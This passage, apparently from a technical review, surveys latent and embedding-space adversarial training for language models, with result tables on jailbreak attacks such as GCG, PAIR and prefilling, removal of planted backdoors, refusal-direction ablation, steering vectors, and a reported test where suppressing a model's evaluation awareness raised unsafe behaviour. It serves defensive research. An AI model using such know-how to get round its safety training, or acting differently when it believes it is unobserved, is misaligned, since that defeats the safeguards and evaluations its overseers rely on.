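Evidence on how far robustness transfers to unseen changes is mixed. Kang and colleagues found in 2019 that training against L1, L2 or L-infinity attacks made networks more robust to elastic distortions and JPEG artefacts on 100 ImageNet classes. For some other pairings of training attack and test distortion, as Kireev and colleagues note, training made the networks less robust. Rusak and colleagues found that an L-infinity-trained model was slightly less robust to elastic distortions and JPEG artefacts on the full ImageNet. Different perturbation budgets could explain the disagreement, since changing the budget alone reversed the result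 on CIFAR-10-C.

Tests on "unseen" changes can also include some that resemble the training perturbations. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of ordinary image edits, reached 48.3% on ImageNet-C, compared with 51.1% for learned noise. Without the noise corruptions, AugMix leads by 50.4% to 47.7%. But AugMix may also have an unfair advantage. Rusak and colleagues point out that one of its edits, which reduces the number of brightness levels, looks much like the test's JPEG compression.

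## Training against perturbed activations in language models

A prompt is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one token cannot be changed into another by small steps. An attacker looking for a more harmful prompt therefore has to try replacing tokens, which takes a lot of computation. Inside the model, however, each token becomes a vector of several thousand numbers, called activations, which can change by any amount. A trainer can therefore search an L2 ball around these activations with the same PGD update used for images.

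*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) compares the computation needed to train against perturbed token embeddings, the model's first layer of activations, with that needed for R2D2, which trains on adversarial prompts made of real tokens. R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes to produce one adversarial example, while the embedding attack needs 10 of each. One weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the embedding method, although R2D2's batches were four times larger.

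Users of a deployed model normally can't change its activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) explain in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that they perturb activations during training to make the model behave well on inputs its developers didn't foresee, rather than to make it resist such perturbations.

### How latent adversarial training works

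Latent adversarial training adds the perturbation to hidden activations. Write f for the part of the model up to a chosen layer and g for the rest. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Run the prompt x up to the chosen layer to get its activations f(x).
2. Hold the weights fixed and use PGD to find a perturbation δ, with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, that makes g(f(x) + δ) behave badly.
3. Hold δ fixed and update the weights so that the model gives the desired answer despite the perturbation.
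4. Train on ordinary prompts without a perturbation, so that the model stays useful.

The perturbation is usually added to the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Casper and colleagues perturbed one fairly early layer, such as layer 4 of 32. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues got better results by perturbing four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit on the perturbation's length (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, 2024). Both groups chose ε by trial and error. Casper and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what a given L2 length means in activation space, whereas people can look at an image to judge how much a perturbation of length 0.5 changes it.

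The loss depends on whether the attack has a target. An untargeted attacker only tries to make the desired answer y less likely. A targeted attacker also has an example ỹ of the unwanted answer, and Sheshadri and colleagues have it minimise

−log P(ỹ | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − P(y | f(x) + δ)).

The weight update minimises the same expression with y and ỹ swapped. The perturbation applies only to the prompt's activations, because the attack and the defence use different answers.

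A later implementation, in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), runs 16 PGD steps and then makes four weight updates. If all four updates reuse the same perturbation, training takes an average of 5 passes per update, instead of the 17 it would take to run PGD before each one. But PGD chose the perturbation for the weights as they were before the first update, so the attack may be weaker by the fourth.

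### Untargeted perturbations

Casper and colleagues tested whether untargeted training fixes problems that the trainer has no examples of. They planted trojans, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Then they trained further on clean data with latent perturbations, with ordinary adversarial perturbations (of pixels for images and embeddings for text) or with random latent noise. For each method they varied ε and plotted the best combinations of clean and robust performance.

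On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with latent training did best throughout. Its improvement in the area under this curve was 68% greater than that from ordinary adversarial training, both for 18 kinds of unseen attack and for trojans triggered by a patch, but only 1.5% greater for trojans triggered by natural features of the image. Ordinary adversarial training often made the network more vulnerable to the unseen attacks.

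The gains on text were much smaller. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, latent training's advantage was about 1% for both human-written attacks and trojans. Casper and colleagues chose the layer by comparing clean and robust performance across layers. The other methods involved no such choice, and this difference alone could explain a 1% advantage.

Results for text generation depended on the dataset. Casper and colleagues planted the same eight trojans in Llama-2-7B-chat in two experiments. Latent training removed the trojans better than embedding-space training in the experiment with Anthropic's dataset of preferred and rejected replies, but worse in the one with BeaverTails, a dataset of harmless and harmful replies. With some settings, all three methods made a trojan more entrenched. The study is therefore good evidence for latent training on images but only weak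 evidence for it on language models.

### Targeted perturbations

Sheshadri and colleagues used targeted perturbations to train models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. They started from refusal training, which teaches the model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, and added embedding-space and latent perturbations. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. The attack columns show the share of attempts that succeeded, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

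| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot with GCG | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 15.1% | 19.7% | 16.5% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% | 63.9% |
| With embedding and latent perturbations | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.3% |

The perturbations clearly help, though they lower the MMLU score by 2.6 points. But the comparison doesn't include embedding perturbations alone, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from perturbing the hidden layers. Sheshadri and colleagues did test embedding perturbations alone on Llama-2-7B-chat, and this reduced every attack's success rate to 4.3% or less. That left little room for improvement, though adding latent perturbations gave the best average robustness.

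Compared with refusal training, both versions took about 9 times as many passes, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. In practice, the version with latent perturbations used about 1/36 as many GPU hours as R2D2.

When Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with untargeted rather than targeted perturbations, it lost less general ability and resisted most attacks about equally well, but it did much worse against prefilling and GCG.

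The best evidence for latent perturbations comes from removing backdoors (also called trojans), because those experiments compared the same training with and without the perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that another group had trained to behave harmfully on seeing a secret trigger. They had examples of harmful text but not the triggers. For one model, a reward model's average score for replies to prompts with the trigger was −10.1 before their training, −4.3 after ordinary preference training and 2.5 after preference training with latent perturbations. The pattern was similar for the other four models, and scores without the trigger fell only slightly or not at all.

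Latent perturbations also made it harder to restore knowledge that training had removed. Retraining on two examples closed 75% of the gap to the original model after ordinary unlearning, and 60% after unlearning with latent perturbations. A stronger adversary wasn't always better. With one unlearning method, perturbing an earlier layer required a smaller ε, because a larger one stopped the model from unlearning at all.

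Other groups have since confirmed that the method works against prompts, though not always as well. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) tested the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. GCG succeeded 9.1% of the time, compared with 27.1% on the original model. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the prompt, still succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 29.9%.

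### Activations that no prompt can produce

The subset argument doesn't carry over neatly from images. An L2 ball around a prompt's activations contains points that no prompt can produce, and a jailbreak can produce activations far outside the ball. Resisting every perturbation in the ball therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to any particular prompt. The worst perturbation may also exploit a weakness that no user could reach, so training against it might waste capacity.

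Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, almost surely moves them to points that no prompt can reach. There are finitely many prompts up to any given length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. For models with smooth units and randomly initialised weights, the probability that a steered activation exactly matches one of those points is zero, even after training. A vector built to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

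An exact match is a very strict requirement, though. Most perturbations of an image don't correspond exactly to a real image file either, because files store each value as one of 256 levels. Rounding a CIFAR-10 image to those levels typically moves it by an L2 distance of only about 0.06, so the mismatch hardly matters at a budget of 0.5. The theorem doesn't address how close the nearest prompt's activations are to the perturbed ones, which is what matters for language models.

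Mishra and colleagues' experiments suggest that steered activations aren't very close to those that prompts produce. In three small models, they compared steered activations with those that each token in the vocabulary would produce at the same position. None came near, and the closest was usually the token already in the prompt, which produces ordinary behaviour. They also tried long prompts containing many examples of compliance. With enough examples the model began to comply, but its activations moved further from the steered ones.

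Distance can be misleading here because a long prompt changes many things at once. Suppose steering moves the activations by (−1, 0), where the first coordinate controls refusal, and a long prompt moves them by (−1, 3). Both change refusal equally, but the long prompt ends up 3 away from the steered point, while the original prompt is only 1 away. A perturbation can therefore be relevant to training even if it is unreachable.

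Latent adversarial training can protect a model against the prompts it is meant to stop while giving it little protection against someone with access to its activations. Mishra and colleagues tested a Llama-3-8B trained this way on 572 harmful requests. A simple prompt-based attack succeeded on none of them, compared with 93% for the original model, but steering still succeeded on 91%.

Researchers have tried to keep perturbations realistic. Casper and colleagues clipped each perturbed activation to the range seen in the current batch. They also tried allowing larger changes in neurons that normally vary more, which made no clear difference. Sheshadri and colleagues scaled perturbations in a similar way when removing a model's knowledge of Harry Potter. The model retained more of that knowledge but also more of its general ability, although they had also changed which weights were trained.

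### Perturbing only the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues perturbed only the model's input embeddings. They limited each token's perturbation to an L2 ball with a radius of 5% to 30% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. The attack took ten signed-gradient steps towards a harmful answer.

In a test on 40 harmful requests, they compared their version of the Zephyr-7B model with one trained by R2D2. GCG succeeded on 5% of requests against their model and 0% against the R2D2 model, which had been trained on GCG. PAIR succeeded on 10% against their model and 60% against the R2D2 model according to the results table, though the text gives 40%. Their model also answered 99% of harmless requests written in the same style as the harmful ones, while the R2D2 model answered 42.5%. Even though it was trained against real tokens, the R2D2 model had apparently learned to refuse requests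 for their style rather than their harmfulness.

The perturbations were necessary for most of the gain in robustness. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained a small Gemma model with the same loss but no perturbations, GCG's success rate fell only 2.5 points from 70%. With the perturbations, it fell 52.5 points.

Later work tries to explain why training on perturbed embeddings helps against attacks that use real tokens. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves, for simplified linear transformers, that a larger embedding perturbation in training gives a better bound on the damage from adversarial tokens. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), MixAT adds some real-token attacks to embedding-space training and improves robustness with a similar running time.

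### Removing one direction

Refusal-feature adversarial training (Yu et al.) computes its perturbation directly instead of searching for one. It uses the "refusal feature", which is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. During training, it subtracts this vector from the activations of harmful requests half the time, and the model still has to refuse. It recomputes the vector every four updates, which requires only a few extra forward passes.

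The direction is a sensible choice because real jailbreaks seem to use it. Yu and colleagues ran four kinds of prompt attack on three models and found that successful attacks moved the activations in a direction roughly opposite to the refusal feature. When they restored the feature to its usual value, the attacks almost stopped working. There is no similar evidence linking unrestricted PGD perturbations to real attacks.

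They also claim that removing the feature approximates the worst possible perturbation, but their test is much too weak to show this. They ranked the refusal feature against 99 random directions of the same length. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 99 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the gradient. If the loss is nearly linear, a direction could therefore raise the loss more than all 99 while raising it only about 5% as much as the best possible direction. A comparison with PGD would have been far more informative.

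Training against the single direction worked well. The next table shows attack success rates on Llama-3-8B and the number of passes per update.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written jailbreaks | Refusal feature removed | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 53.3% | 0 / 0 |
| Embedding-space PGD | 11.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 36.5% | 11 / 11 |
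| Latent PGD | 9.1% | 20.7% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 45.0% | 11 / 11 |
| Refusal feature | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 1.5 / 1 |

Averaged over the four prompt attacks, the attack success rate is 9.2% after training with embedding-space PGD, 9.0% with latent PGD and 7.8% with refusal-feature training. The large difference under feature removal is expected because only one of the models was trained against it. Refusal-feature training beat embedding-space PGD more clearly on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. On Mistral, for example, PAIR succeeded 21.8% of the time after refusal-feature training, compared with 45.7% after training with embedding-space PGD.

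Training against the weaker adversary therefore worked at least as well as training against the stronger one, with about a ninth of the passes. But Yu and colleagues didn't compare the methods at equal computation, and another group had trained the latent PGD model on its own data. A one-step embedding attack would need only two forward and two backward passes, close to the number the refusal-feature method needs. Comparing these two methods directly would show whether the benefit comes from the choice of direction or from skipping unnecessary PGD steps.

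The single direction also misses some attacks. Some GCG prompts that still worked had made the model switch to another language or to slang, which the harmless requests used to compute the refusal feature didn't represent.

### Many learned directions

In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this blind spot by learning many steering vectors at once. They add each vector at an early layer and measure the average change it causes at a later layer over a batch of harmful prompts. These average changes form the columns of a matrix, and training maximises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This favours vectors whose effects are large and differ from one another. For example, two vectors that each cause a change of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 2 if the changes are perpendicular, but only about 1.41 if they are identical.

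Each vector is shared by all prompts, like a universal perturbation for images, and the method needs no examples of harmful answers. The table compares the method with targeted latent training and refusal-feature training. Harmfulness scores run from 0 to 100 and are averages over seven jailbreak methods. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refuses.

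| Training | Harmfulness: Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Over-refusal: Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 15.7 | 50.8 | 5.6% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Targeted latent | 10.2 | 6.6 | 12.7 | 21.5% | 38.4% | 4.7% |
| Refusal feature | 8.9 | 7.2 | 12.1 | 16.7% | 29.9% | 3.6% |
| Many directions | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 12.5% | 19.5% | 4.2% |

Targeted latent training and refusal-feature training scored within about 1.3 points of each other on every model, which supports Yu and colleagues' finding that a fixed direction can replace the search. Training with many directions did better than either. On Llama-3-8B, about two-thirds of its advantage over targeted latent training came from a single jailbreak method that disguises requests as code.

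Chen and colleagues argue that the variety of the vectors matters more than their number. In an experiment on Qwen, training on the 64 most dissimilar vectors worked as well as training on all 512, and both beat training on a single targeted vector. This shows that 64 vectors were enough, but to separate variety from number, they would also have needed to train on 64 similar vectors. They gave every method the same base model and adapter settings, but that doesn't ensure equal computation.

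*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) makes a common criticism of latent adversarial training, that it needs more than 150,000 training samples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama-3-8B complied with 99.8% of harmless requests in their own test, but in Chen and colleagues' tests, targeted latent training nearly quadrupled refusals of borderline requests. This loss of usefulness is easy to miss if the test includes only plainly harmless requests.

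Learned vectors may also help auditors who never train against them. Chen and colleagues' vectors brought out several kinds of harmful behaviour, including role-play, code and replies in other languages, without any examples of them. Mishra and colleagues describe an Anthropic test of Claude 4.5, which gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests. Steering that suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated increased unsafe behaviour, with a misalignment rate of 8% in one trial. Steering can therefore reveal behaviour that an ordinary test might miss, but it doesn't show that a prompt exists that would cause the same behaviour. An auditor still has to look for one.

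### How close PGD comes to the worst activation

None of these studies measures how close a few PGD steps come to the worst perturbation in activation space. The closest evidence comes from Xhonneux and colleagues, who compared training with one step and with ten. On Gemma, GCG's success rate was 7.5% after one-step training and 17.5% after ten-step training. That is a difference of only four of the 40 test requests, so it is hard to say which version is more robust. MMLU fell by 2.5 points with one step and 1.4 with ten. These results suggest that extra steps add little to training, but they don't show that either attack was near the optimum.

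Xhonneux and colleagues also checked that their attack could break every model when they removed the limit on the perturbation's size. This makes it less likely that the gradients were useless to the attack but, as with images, doesn't rule out a stronger attack. They report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models.

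The contraction proof is somewhat easier to apply to activations than to pixels. Unlike pixels, activations have no fixed range, so the ball keeps its curved surface unless the trainer clips them. Many language models also use smooth units instead of ReLU. But if each layer or token has its own ball, the set of allowed perturbations has flat faces again, and the proof would then need a large enough gradient in every ball. It is unknown whether trained language models meet that condition.

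Some latent attacks may not reach the edge of the ball. The implementation in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* limits the perturbation's length to 6.0 and takes 16 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. If each step had length 0.001, the attack could move at most 0.016 in total. If each step instead changed every value by about 0.001, as some optimisers do, the attack could move a token with 4,096 values by about 1.0 in total. Starting from the centre, it would then reach the limit only if the limit applied to the whole prompt and the prompt had about 35 tokens or more. A trainer could check whether this happens by recording the perturbation's final length and rerunning the attack with 200 steps and several starting points.
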